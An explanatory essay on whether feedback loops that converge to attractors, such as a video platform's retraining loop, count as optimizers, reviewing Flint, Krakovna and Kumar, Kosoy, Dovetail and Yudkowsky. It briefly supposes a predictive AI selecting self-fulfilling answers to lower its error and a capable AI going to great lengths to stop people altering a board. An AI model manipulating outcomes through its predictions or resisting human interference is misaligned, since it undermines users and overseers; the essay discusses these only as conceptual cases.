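# Whether a process that converges to attractor states counts as an optimizer

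## What is a converging feedback loop, and why ask whether it optimizes?

A feedback loop is a process in which the result of one round becomes an input to the next. Some feedback loops converge, meaning that they end up in the same state, or one of a few states, from many starting points and return there after a disturbance. A ball released anywhere on the side of a valley comes to rest at the bottom. Similarly, a recommendation model can settle into a steady pattern of predictions when a company retrains it every week on viewing habits that its own recommendations helped to form.

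A feedback loop can keep reaching the same state, whatever its starting point, even if no part of it has that state as a goal, though from the outside it looks as if it is pursuing one. The valley contains no description of its lowest point, and the recommendation system need not contain a description of the viewing habits it settles on. Whether such a process counts as an optimizer matters because arguments about which AI systems are dangerous rely heavily on that term.

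### States, rules and attractors

Mathematicians describe such loops as dynamical systems, in which the present state and a fixed rule determine the next state. For the ball, the state is its position and velocity, and the rule is how gravity, friction and the shape of the ground change them from one instant to the next. When time runs in separate steps, as it does for a model that a company retrains once a week, the rule is a function, called the update rule, that takes the current state and returns the next one.

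A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. The bottom of the valley is a fixed point, and so is the top of a hill, where a perfectly balanced ball would stay forever. If nudged slightly, a ball at the bottom rolls back, while a ball on the hilltop rolls away. Only the bottom is an attractor, which is a state or set of states that a system moves toward from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up at that attractor. For the ball, the basin is the valley up to its rim.

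Mathematicians have several competing definitions of "attractor". In his lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion*, revised in 2001, John Milnor gives three conditions for the related notion of an attracting set. The rule must map the set onto itself, states that start close enough to the set must stay close to it, and all states in some neighbourhood must end up there. None of the conditions follows from the other two. For example, Milnor describes a rule on a circle under which every point eventually arrives at zero, but points that start just to one side of zero travel all the way round the circle first. Zero is not attracting in his sense because these points don't stay close to it.

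A system can also have more than one attractor. Another of Milnor's examples is the rule that replaces a number x with x²(3 − 2x), which has fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1. From 0.4, the numbers fall to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197 and so on toward 0, while from 0.6 they rise to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803 and so on toward 1. A system that starts at exactly 1/2 stays there, but 1/2 is the border between two basins, not an attractor.

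A "perturbation" is an outside change to either the system's state or its rule. Pushing the ball halfway back up the slope changes the state, and the ball rolls down again. Digging a trench across the slope changes the rule, and the ball may then come to rest somewhere new. Milnor proves that if a rule has a compact attracting set, a slightly different rule still has an attracting set near the old one. But the set can shrink abruptly. Under the rule 2x² − x³, for example, the whole interval from 0 to 1 is an attracting set and both its endpoints are fixed points. Multiplying the rule by 0.9 removes the fixed point at 1, and every path that starts between 0 and 1 then ends at 0.

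In a footnote, Milnor recalls speaking to a group of evolutionary biologists and being surprised that they objected strongly to the word "attractor", because to them it implied that a supernatural or teleological mechanism controlled evolution. He answers that the word describes where typical paths go, and does not suggest an agency in the attractor that pulls paths toward it. This settles what mathematicians mean by the term, but leaves open whether a system with an attractor might be optimizing in some other useful sense.

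### Predictions that change what they predict

The converging loops that matter most for machine learning arise because a prediction can influence its own target. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this influence performativity and trace the worry about it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, and concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. A prediction can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts an empty road, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

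In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon gave a partial answer to Morgenstern. If a forecaster publishes the prediction p, then R(p) is the outcome that follows, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The prediction comes true if R(p) = p, meaning that p is a fixed point of R. If R is continuous, at least one such prediction must exist, because the graph of R is an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, and any such line must touch the diagonal, where R(p) = p. There may be several. For example, if x²(3 − 2x) were the share of visitors who click on a video when the platform predicts the share x, predictions of 0, 1/2 and 1 would all come true.

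The theorem does not establish whether anyone ever reaches such a prediction. In practice, companies that use predictive models rarely try to solve for one. Instead, they use a retraining loop, in which they deploy a model, collect the data it has influenced, fit a new model to those data, deploy that, and repeat. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) splits each round into two steps. Somebody first optimizes the model for the current data, and the data then shift because the new model is in use.

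Their examples show how much the second step can vary. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. Some school districts in the United States predict which pupils will fail to graduate and spend extra resources on them. If the extra help works, the predictions turn out to be wrong, as the schools intend. Other borrowers may notice what a model rewards and change how they pay to suit it.

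A model in such a loop can be performatively stable or performatively optimal, and it can have either property without the other. It is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining it returns the same model (*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, 2026). It is performatively optimal if no other model that could be deployed would have a lower expected error, when each model is measured on the data that its own deployment produces.

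### Watch time on a video platform

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives an example of such a loop, in which a platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. Hardt's version has a prediction for every video and uses no specific numbers. A single video is enough here, so the state of the system is one number, the predicted watch time f in minutes.

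Suppose the actual mean watch time is 10 + 0.5f minutes. Visitors would watch for 10 minutes on average if the platform predicted zero minutes and gave the video little prominence, and each predicted minute adds half a minute of actual watching by making the video more prominent. The 10 minutes, the factor of 0.5 and the starting values below are illustrative, not measurements from any platform.

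In each round, the platform fits its prediction to the watch times it has just observed. If it minimizes squared error, it predicts their mean, so f becomes 10 + 0.5f. This gives the following predictions.

| Round | Starting from 0 | Starting from 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 22.5 |

Both columns approach 20, and the remaining distance halves in every round. The number 20 is the fixed point, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and an attractor whose basin contains every possible starting prediction. At that point the model is performatively stable, meaning that the next round of fitting doesn't change it. The platform predicts 20 minutes and visitors watch for 20 minutes, 10 of them only because of the prediction.

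The two kinds of perturbation have different effects in this loop too. If someone overwrites the prediction of 20 with 32, the following rounds give 26, 23 and 21.5, and the predictions continue to return toward 20. If instead the video improves, so that visitors would watch for 12 minutes without any help, the rule becomes 12 + 0.5f, and the predictions move to 24 and stay there.

Hardt's general update rule, written for one video, is

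f′ = (αf* + βf) / (1 + δ)

Here f is the prediction in use and f′ is the prediction that replaces it. Hardt calls f* the stable signal, meaning the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video. The factor α is the strength of that signal, and β is the strength of the feedback from prediction to outcome. A positive β makes predictions partly self-fulfilling, and a negative β, as in the traffic case, makes them partly self-defeating. The platform may also impose a penalty δ on large predictions.

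The formula follows from the fitting step. The platform picks the number a that minimizes the average of (a − Y)² + δa², where Y is the observed watch time. That number is the mean of Y divided by 1 + δ, and the mean of Y is αf* + βf while f is in use. The fixed point is therefore αf*/(1 + δ − β), and the predictions converge to it from any starting value if |β| < 1 + δ. In the running example, αf* is 10, β is 0.5 and δ is 0, so the fixed point is 20. Raising δ to 0.25 would lower it to about 13.3, but visitors would watch for about 16.7 minutes on average, because the penalty keeps each prediction below the mean it is meant to match.

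The platform's code has an objective to fit the current data, but no objective about which watch time should result. The fitting procedure takes a list of watch times and returns a number, and it would work the same way if predictions had no effect on visitors' behaviour. In that case, it would return 10 immediately and keep returning it. The code and the visitors' behaviour together produce the number 20, and an engineer could write and test every line of the code without knowing that the loop would settle there.

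### Why it matters for systems that only predict

A recurring idea in AI safety is to build systems that only answer questions, on the theory that a system with no aims of its own cannot pursue bad ones. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) traces such designs back to work by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke in 2018. In a prominent recent version, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that developers would explicitly train to be non-agentic.

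Bengio and his colleagues concede that performativity complicates the idea. Even an AI that honestly tries to predict correctly can influence the outcome by predicting it. When several predictions would each come true if made, the AI in effect chooses among them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* makes this difficulty more precise. Requiring only that an answer still hold after it is announced is a weak condition, since several answers typically meet it, and a predictor scored against the actual outcome could in principle lower its error by picking whichever of them suited it.

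In the simpler watch-time loop, only one prediction is self-fulfilling, so there is nothing to select, yet the platform still moves its visitors from 10 minutes of watching toward 20. A loop with several self-fulfilling predictions doesn't need to select among them either, because its starting point can determine where it ends. If retraining changed each prediction x to x²(3 − 2x), a platform that started with a prediction of 0.4 would drift toward a video that nobody clicks on, and one that started at 0.6 would drift toward a video that everybody clicks on. So a purely predictive system can have a large and regular effect on the world through a process that involves no preference for that effect, and the arguments that connect danger with goals do not obviously cover that process.

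### Three questions to keep apart

The question of whether the whole loop optimizes treats the fitting code, the ranking, the visitors and the data they generate as one system. This fits the approach in Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), which counts even a ball in a valley as an optimizing system and does not assume that a separate engine, agent or mind does the optimizing.

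A separate question is whether the loop contains an optimizer, meaning a part to which we can attribute the optimization. In a valley with a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot is an obvious candidate. In the watch-time loop, the natural candidate is the fitting procedure. It certainly optimizes the match between a number and last week's data, but the loop's regular effect is on how long people watch. Someone could therefore accept that the loop as a whole optimizes but deny that any part of it optimizes watch time.

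Whether the loop optimizes doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. A landslide can bury a village although it has no objective, while a chess program that searches for winning moves harms nobody. Whether it is bad that visitors watch for 20 minutes instead of 10 depends on what they are watching, what they would otherwise have done with the time, and how many people the platform reaches.

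## Does having a basin of attraction make a system an optimizing system?

A system with a basin of attraction is an optimizing system, by Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization*, if it tends to move toward a small "target configuration set" from any starting point in a larger basin, even when something disturbs it on the way. The definition doesn't mention goals, plans or search, so it is a natural first test for a retraining loop, which may have none of them.

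### The definition applied to a square root

Flint's first example is a program that uses gradient descent to compute the square root of 2. It stores an estimate x, which starts at 1, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. At each step, the program calculates the slope of this expression, which is 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts 0.001 times the slope from x. The first step takes the estimate from 1 to 1.004, and later steps bring it very close to 1.41421.

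If someone overwrites the estimate in Flint's program with 5 partway through a run, the next step moves it back toward the square root of 2, and the program eventually gives the same answer as before. A typical program would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable it still needed.

The target set is the set of states that the system moves toward. In this example it has one member, the state where x is the square root of 2. Other systems have target sets with many members, and a perturbation may change which one the system reaches.

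The basin has to be larger than the target set. Flint's program meets this condition easily, because any start between 0 and 15.8 leads to the square root of 2. Flint takes the basin to be every number that the variable can hold, but some of those numbers don't lead there. From −1, the program goes to −1.41421, whose square is also 2. From 0, it stops immediately because the slope there is zero. From 100, the first step overshoots to about −3,899, and the estimates then get further away with each step.

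Flint also requires the tendency to survive perturbations, but only along some dimensions. The program recovers from a change to x, but a change to its instructions would probably stop it from working.

Flint also insists on applying the definition to complete physical systems, so the system in this example is the whole computer, not just the number x. Otherwise, he argues, we would be studying an inert object while something outside it did the optimizing. But any sealed physical system eventually runs out of power and decays, so he suggests either assuming an outside source of power or asking only whether the system moves toward its target up to some time T.

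### What passes, what fails and by how much

Flint works through a series of physical cases, five of which show how he uses the definition.

| System | Possible target | After a disturbance | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Ball at the bottom | The ball rolls back down | Yes |
| Ball in a valley with a robot | Ball at the bottom | The ball rolls back, and the robot lifts it over any new barrier | Yes, a stronger one |
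| Tree | A full-grown tree | The tree regrows, perhaps in a different shape | Yes |
| Moving billiard balls | One resting arrangement | The balls come to rest in a different arrangement | No |
| Satellite | One orbit | The satellite stays in a different orbit | No |

The billiard balls and the satellite both fail because they don't recover. Elsewhere in the essay, Flint gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, an attractor in the form of a repeating loop. His verdict in the table conflicts with this example and is the better of the two, because the neighbouring orbits are also repeating loops and a satellite has no tendency to move from one to another.

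Flint compares optimizing systems on three scales. One scale, robustness, is how many kinds of perturbation a system can absorb and how large they can be. The ball in the valley recovers from changes to its position and velocity, but it would not reach the bottom if someone turned it into a cube. Adding a robot that can lift the ball over obstacles lets the system recover from more changes. Flint concludes that systems differ in how strongly they optimize, with no sharp line between optimizing and non-optimizing systems.

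"Duality" is how far we can separate the part of a system that optimizes from the part it acts on. The robot and the ball are easy to separate, and they also differ in how much disturbance they can tolerate. Someone can push the ball a long way without changing the result, but a single wrong bit in the robot's memory may disable it.

A tree has no separate part that does the optimizing. Its DNA isn't such a part, because every cell has a copy, so damage to a few copies hardly affects the tree's growth, and DNA does nothing without the cell around it. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it isn't a part of this tree that makes it grow.

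"Retargetability" is whether a microscopic change can produce an equally robust system with a different target. If someone reverses a sign in the robot's code, the robot may carry the ball to the highest point in the valley and keep it there. No such change will make a ball without a robot roll somewhere else. The tree is in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

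### Bottle caps and livers

Flint also wanted to address two objections that the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan had raised to earlier definitions. One of those definitions, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, identifies optimization by outcomes that rank high in an agent's preferences but would be unlikely to arise on their own. Filan pointed out that some definitions would absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle when the water could otherwise be in far more places.

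Flint replies that the bottle cap fails his test because the basin is no larger than the target set. Water that starts inside the bottle stays there, but water that starts outside doesn't go in. Dovetail, a group that researches the theory of agents and optimization, still lists the cap as a difficult case on its page *Defining optimization*. According to Dovetail, adding the cap is a very small change that greatly reduces the number of states the system can reach later, yet most people wouldn't say it adds an optimizer.

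A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under Flint's essay, proposed a different cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but not out. If the bottle is in a sealed room, any molecule loose in the room will sooner or later hit the cap and end up inside. This is not an optimizing system if the basin contains only the states with all the water in the bottle, as Flint defined it, but it is one if the basin includes states with water anywhere in the room. The classification changes even though the bottle, the cap and the water behave in exactly the same way.

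The problem goes away if we choose only the target set and let the system's behaviour determine the basin. For the one-way cap, the basin is every arrangement of water in the room. For an ordinary cap, it is only the arrangements with all the water already inside. So the one-way cap correctly counts as an optimizing system, and the ordinary cap does not.

We still have to choose the target set and the boundary of the system. The same researcher pointed out that air resistance gradually slows a satellite in a low orbit. If the target is "wreckage on the ground", the satellite is an optimizing system much like the ball in the valley. A satellite with thrusters that correct its course is an optimizing system with its orbit as the target, and air resistance is one of the perturbations it overcomes.

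Flint doesn't say how much larger than the target set the basin has to be. He doesn't count the universe as a whole as an optimizing system, even though it tends toward maximum disorder, because almost all its possible states are already close to that. The researcher disagreed, since a system that brings nearly every possible state to its target could equally be called a strong optimizer.

Another commenter questioned whether the basin needs to be larger than the target set at all. Suppose a very capable AI guards a chess position for as long as it can, but stops once anyone has moved a piece. Like the bottle cap, it only keeps the world in its current state, so the target set and the basin are the same and it fails the test. This case is a more serious difficulty than the bottle cap because the AI might go to great lengths to stop people from touching the board.

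Filan's other example was the liver. A person trying to make money would fail without one, so a definition based only on results might imply that the liver is an optimizer of income. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, but that the question of which part does the optimizing may have no answer. He compares it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

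Filan replied in the comments that a liver is clearly an optimizer, because it reliably performs tasks for the body and keeps conditions there stable, but he denied that it optimizes income. This seems right, and it means that the question of whether a part is an optimizer is incomplete until we say what the part is supposed to be optimizing.

### A test in the Game of Life

A physical system such as a tree has too many possible states for anyone to check the definition exactly. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) therefore studied the question in a much simpler system. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each live or dead. A cell is live in the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours now, or if it is live now and has exactly two. These rules produce patterns that stay still, travel across the grid or destroy other patterns.

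They matched some of these patterns with Flint's cases. A block, a square of four live cells, stays as it is but is easy to break up, so it corresponds to the bottle cap and doesn't count as an optimizing system. A glider travels diagonally, and a disturbance can send it in a new direction, so it corresponds to the satellite and doesn't count either. An eater is a stationary pattern that can destroy an arriving glider and then return to its original shape. It counts as an optimizing system because, like the ball in a valley, it reaches the same end state from many different starting states. The ball with a robot would correspond to a hypothetical eater that moved around the board looking for patterns to destroy.

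To make the comparison exact, Krakovna and Kumar place a pattern p in a set C of surroundings, called contexts, and choose a property P, which is a set of board states. The pattern is robust for P within C if the board reaches a state in P from every context in C. For example, let C be all the boards with gliders heading for the eater and nothing else, and let P be the board with only the eater left on it. The eater is then robust for P within C.

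The basin of attraction is then the largest set of contexts in which p is robust for P, which rules out the freedom that caused trouble with the one-way cap. Conversely, for a given set of contexts, we can look for the smallest property that the pattern reliably brings about. Krakovna and Kumar relate this to a "behavioral objective", a goal that a system appears to have when we judge it only by its behavior in a range of situations.

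Their definition of retargetability is similar. A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal. The set of contexts must be the same for every goal. For example, rotating a glider gun, which repeatedly produces gliders, can send them into any quarter of the board. Changing the input to a pattern that works as a computer can also change its output.

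This second example led them to suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. If a small change gives the computer a new target, a stray glider that alters its input can change the target by accident.

The exercise also showed a weakness in the definition: a system can meet it simply because the perturbations considered are too easy to recover from. Krakovna and Kumar first counted the empty board as an optimizing system because a few stray live cells usually die out and leave it empty again. They then noticed that any finite pattern recovers in the same way from stray cells that die out in the empty space around it. Every finite pattern, including the block, would then count as an optimizing system, and they corrected the post because this result was "not very interesting". Their definitions don't yet exclude such cases, since Krakovna and Kumar left open how to measure the size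 of a set of contexts or of a property.

### The watch-time loop passes

The watch-time loop meets all of Flint's conditions. Its target set is the prediction of 20 minutes, its basin contains every possible starting prediction, and the prediction returns to 20 minutes if someone overwrites it. The loop also recovers from a week of bad data, because one wrong mean in the logs has the same effect as overwriting the prediction.

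The system is much less robust to changes in how its visitors respond to predictions. If each predicted minute added 1.2 minutes of watching instead of 0.5, the predictions would rise from 20 to 34, then to 50.8, and keep growing. The length of the video would eventually limit them, but they would no longer return to 20.

The loop is easy to retarget. A penalty δ of 0.25 moves the fixed point to about 13.3. The new system is at least as robust as the old one, since each round removes 60% of the remaining distance to the fixed point, compared with 50% before. An engineer who knew how visitors respond could make the predictions settle at any positive number T by setting δ to 10/T − 0.5. A target of 40 minutes would need a δ of −0.25, which rewards large predictions.

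On this scale, the loop is closer to the robot than to the ball in the valley, since changing one number in a settings file is enough to retarget it. But while the robot's memory contains the place where the ball should go, the settings file contains 0.25 rather than the new target, 13.3, which depends on both that setting and the visitors' behaviour. So retargetability doesn't show that a system stores a description of its target.

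Someone could also retarget the loop by accident. One commenter on Flint's essay noted that tampering with a heating system's sensor can change its target temperature, just as turning its dial can. The platform's sensor is its log of watch times. If the log recorded only 80% of each visit, the predictions would again settle at about 13.3, because multiplying by 0.8 is the same as dividing by 1.25. The loop recovers from a fault that lasts a week but gets a new target if the fault persists, which is the conflict that Krakovna and Kumar suspected.

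Their idea of a smallest property helps show what the loop reliably brings about. Here the pattern is the platform's code, and the context is the video and its audience. If visitors would watch a video for q minutes without any help, the original loop's prediction settles at 2q. When q is fixed at 10, the prediction always reaches 20. If q can range from 8 to 12, the most we can say in advance is that the prediction will end up between 16 and 24.

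In each of these contexts, however, the prediction ends up equal to the mean watch time for any feedback strength between −1 and 1. Across many videos, then, the loop behaves like a system for making predictions match outcomes, and 20 minutes is where it ends up for one video.

### Where the optimizer might be

A system can pass Flint's test as a whole without containing an optimizer. Dovetail's *Optimizer* suggests looking for one by comparing two states of a system that differ in only one region. If one state leads to optimization and the other doesn't, that is good evidence that the optimization is due to that region.

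The stored prediction is not the optimizer by this test, because changing it from 0 to 60 affects neither whether the loop converges nor where it ends up. The rest of the loop acts on the prediction, as the robot acts on the ball in the valley.

The retraining code does better on Dovetail's test. If someone replaces it with code that leaves last week's prediction unchanged, a prediction of 32 stays at 32 and the loop no longer converges. Under the test, this is evidence that the optimization is due to the code.

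But the visitors can also pass the test. The loop converges with the original visitors, but not with visitors who add 1.2 minutes for each predicted minute. With visitors who ignore the predictions, it converges immediately, to 10 instead of 20. The retraining code is therefore the best candidate for explaining why the predictions converge at all. To explain why they converge to 20, we need the code, the ranking of the videos and the visitors' habits, and there is no good reason to choose one of these as the optimizer.

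The test also brings back the problem of the liver. A person without a working liver will earn much less than an otherwise identical person who has one, so the test gives evidence that the liver optimizes income. The test picks out any part that the result depends on, and a complicated system has many such parts.

Dovetail itself doubts that the test is sufficient. It notes that changing any single part of a system might lead to optimization even though changing several together would not. A part that is an optimizer may also stop being one if someone moves it or changes its surroundings.

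According to *Optimizer*, we could judge how robust an optimizer is by how much its surroundings can change before it stops working. For the platform's code, this is the range of feedback strengths at which the predictions converge. A penalty of 0.25 widens that range from between −1 and 1 to between −1.25 and 1.25. An engineer who added the penalty to make the predictions more stable would also move the point at which they settle.

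### Is this just the definition of an attractor?

Flint says his concept is very close to that of a dynamical system with one or more attractors. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued in a review of the essay that the two concepts are the same. She considers the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system that moves toward its target from everywhere in the basin will also do so after any perturbation that leaves it in the basin.

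This is correct for changes to a system's state. Flint treats everything in the physical system, including the video, as part of its state, so this also covers changes to the system's rule, such as an improvement to the video that raises its unaided watch time from 10 minutes to 12. The state of the loop is then a pair of numbers (q, f), where q is the unaided watch time and f is the prediction. The target set is the line f = 2q. The loop reaches this line by changing only f, so it goes from (10, 0) to (10, 20) and from (12, 0) to (12, 24).

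Flint wrote that he had not found out whether mathematicians study attractors that work along only some of a system's dimensions. Kosoy replied that this is completely standard.

Her main objection is that the definition leaves out learning. She describes an agent as able to bring about a particular outcome in any of a class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. She thinks we need this feature to distinguish the risks of AI from those of a pandemic, in which bacteria also spread reliably.

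By her standard, the watch-time loop may count as learning to achieve accurate predictions, but not 20 minutes of watching. It starts without information about how good a video is or how visitors will respond, and still ends up with an accurate prediction for a wide range of videos and audiences. However, a better video raises watch time to 24 minutes, and nothing in the loop then pushes it back to 20.

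Kosoy also complains that Flint gives no example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, only a tree. The retraining loop is a reasonable candidate because it consists largely of machine learning, passes Flint's test, and doesn't steer different audiences toward one watch time. She might answer that the loop is too weak to matter, since she expects agency to be hard to avoid in any system powerful enough to have a decisive effect on the world.

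Dovetail is willing to say that attractors represent optimizers, a conclusion that Kosoy treats as a shortcoming. *Defining optimization* acknowledges that optimization has no accepted formal definition, and that most attempts at one would count any path toward an attractor. People usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive, and a very simple system with an attractor is neither. Dovetail still counts such systems, but regards agents as the more interesting kind of optimizer.

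Much of this disagreement is about which word to use. Flint, Kosoy and Dovetail could all agree that the watch-time loop has an attractor but no plan to increase watching. They differ over whether it helps to start with a category that includes both the loop and a planning agent.

Another commenter objected that Flint's definition excludes things that clearly optimize. The definition requires a process that moves toward its target over time, but a program can solve some optimization problems directly. For example, it could find a function's minimum by deriving a formula for the slope and using algebra to find where the slope is zero, without making and improving a series of estimates.

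Flint conceded that his definition doesn't match the usual meaning of "optimization" here. But he pointed out that most methods people use in practice work by repeated improvement, even for problems that have direct solutions. Direct methods also lack the feature he wanted to capture, which is the ability to keep moving toward a target despite disturbances. If an error occurs halfway through Gaussian elimination, a direct method for solving systems of equations, the later steps carry the error forward and can make it worse.

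The same contrast exists for the video platform. Someone who knew that visitors watch for 10 + 0.5f minutes could write a short script that solves f = 10 + 0.5f and stores the answer, 20. If a colleague later changed the stored number to 32, it would stay there, so the script would fail Flint's test unless the platform ran it again. The retraining loop passes the test without solving the equation.

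## Can optimization be measured, and does every process then score?

Flint's definition separates systems that optimize from systems that don't, but his three scales compare optimizing systems only roughly. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a numerical measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks the possible outcomes of a process from best to worst and calculates how small a share of them is at least as good as the one the process reached. The main weakness of this measure is that it applies to any process that has an outcome, including a retraining loop.

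### From a ranking to a number of bits

To calculate the score, we count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one and divide by the number of possible outcomes. The resulting shares can be extremely small. Yudkowsky's example is that someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. He therefore takes the logarithm to base 2 and reverses its sign. If there are N possible outcomes, and n of them rank at least as high as the outcome x, then

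optimization power of x = −log₂(n/N) bits

Each additional bit halves the share. Out of eight outcomes, the best scores 3 bits, the second best 2 bits and the worst none.

Suppose the watch-time loop's prediction can settle at any whole number of minutes from 0 to 63, and rank these 64 values by how close they are to 20. No other value ranks as high as 20, so the loop scores −log₂(1/64), or 6 bits, for settling there. The table shows the run that starts at 0. Since the loop passes through fractions of a minute, the third column counts the whole-minute values at least as close to 20 as the current prediction.

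| Round | Prediction | Values at least as close to 20 | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 41 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 15 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 19.375 | 1 | 6.0 |

The score depends on when we measure the outcome. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that someone has to choose either a time to measure or a test for whether the process has converged, and that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine either one.

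The score also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we count in half-minutes, there are 128 possible values, and hitting 20 scores 7 bits. If every real number from 0 to 64 is possible, the score after t rounds is about t + 0.68 bits. It keeps growing as long as the loop runs, although after about ten rounds the changes are too small for anyone at the platform to notice.

Yudkowsky intends the score to measure surprise, meaning how unlikely such a good outcome would be if nothing were optimizing, so he treats a high score as strong evidence of an optimization process. A commenter on his essay compared this to a well-known misuse of p-values. To judge the evidence, we also need to know how likely the outcome would be if there were an optimizer. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against one, even though chance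 alone would produce something that good only once in 1,024 attempts.

The score doesn't depend on effort, so a process that tries every value in turn gets the same number of bits as one that goes straight to the best. Another commenter thought that finding the highest of many peaks should count for more than climbing a single hill, even if a random guess were equally likely to succeed in both landscapes. Yudkowsky answered that this is a question about effort, which depends on the search method, because a problem that one method can't solve may be trivial for another.

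### Drawing the target around the result

Suppose the video were better, so that visitors would watch it for 23.5 minutes without help. The loop would then settle at 47, because 23.5 + 0.5 × 47 = 47. This outcome scores 0.4 bits if we rank values by closeness to 20, since 48 of the 64 values are at least as close, but 6 bits if we rank them by closeness to 47.

Any of the 64 outcomes scores 6 bits under a ranking that puts it alone at the top, and anyone can write such a ranking after seeing the outcome. The same is true for processes that don't converge. If an engineer once typed 47 into a settings file and nobody has opened the file since, the file also scores 6 bits for containing 47.

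Yudkowsky raises this problem himself. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, how do we know that no mind wanted exactly that sequence? A ranking with that sequence at the top would give the coin 30 bits of optimization power.

We can often tell which states are better for people by finding out what they want, but a converging loop may not want anything. Dovetail notes in *Order-theoretic optimization* that if an optimizing system contains no optimizer, there is nobody for whom one state is better than another. A commenter on another essay suggested inferring the values from the system's behaviour. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, we might assign values to the holes in those proportions. The commenter conceded that it would be somewhat circular to measure the ball's success against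 values inferred from where it usually ends up.

We can choose the list of possible outcomes as freely as we can choose their ranking. Suppose we add ten bits of memory to the platform's server, and the software resets all ten to zero every week. The server can now be in any of 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 combinations of a prediction and a memory pattern. If the best combination is a prediction of 20 with every added bit at zero, the loop scores 16 bits instead of 6. Resetting memory is among the simplest things a computer can do, yet adding a thousand such bits would raise the score by a thousand. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly complained that the score mostly reflects the size of the problem space.

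The ten bits raise the score only if the ranking includes them. If it covers the prediction alone, 1,024 of the 65,536 combinations tie for first place, and the score is still 6. Yudkowsky relies on this kind of separation when he imagines an operation that forces a switch into the position that lets the world survive. By the second law of thermodynamics, the operation must release some disorder elsewhere, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat, but people care about the switch and not the photon. Whoever calculates the score for the watch-time loop likewise has to decide which parts of the outcome to rank and which to ignore.

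### What would have happened anyway?

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the essay under which the rolling-ball comment was posted, reviews several ways to improve the measure. One replaces the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the supposed optimizer does nothing or takes some standard action. The score is then minus the base-2 logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one. If the ten extra bits would have been zero anyway, resetting them no longer raises the score.

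The loop's score depends almost entirely on the default. If all 64 values are equally likely by default, hitting 20 still scores 6 bits. If the platform would otherwise copy the prediction from a randomly chosen similar video, and one in eight of those predictions is 20, the score is 3 bits. If the default is the 10 minutes that visitors would watch unaided, 20 has a default probability of zero and the score is infinite. If the default is the loop's ordinary operation, 20 was certain and the score is 0 bits.

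One commenter objected that, on this approach, somebody who knew everything about a system would never be surprised by it and so would never find an optimizer. Another replied that the default is what we would expect if no optimizer were present, which we can work out even if we know there is one. But to do this for the loop, we have to decide what to leave out. Without the retraining code, the prediction stays where it started, and without the visitors' response to predictions, it goes to 10. Neither part alone explains why the loop reaches 20, so there is no good reason to prefer either default.

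A third commenter thought that choosing the default distribution was essentially the whole problem. The commenter imagined two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the scores differ enormously. A taco is also much easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and a default distribution that reflects this must already include a theory of what makes things difficult.

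*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also replaces the ranking of outcomes with utilities, which are numbers that express how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose there are five outcomes, and one action gives a 70% chance of the second best and a 30% chance of the fourth best. Another gives a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. Which action is better depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, which a ranking leaves out. The essay's formula takes the utility expected by default, measured from the worst possible outcome, and finds what fraction of it comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction.

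If utility falls by one unit for each minute between the prediction and 20, the worst value is 63, which is 43 minutes away. So 20 is 43 units better than the worst. Summed over all 64 values, the advantage over the worst is 1,596 units. With all values equally likely, the fraction is 43/1,596, and hitting 20 scores 5.2 bits instead of 6.

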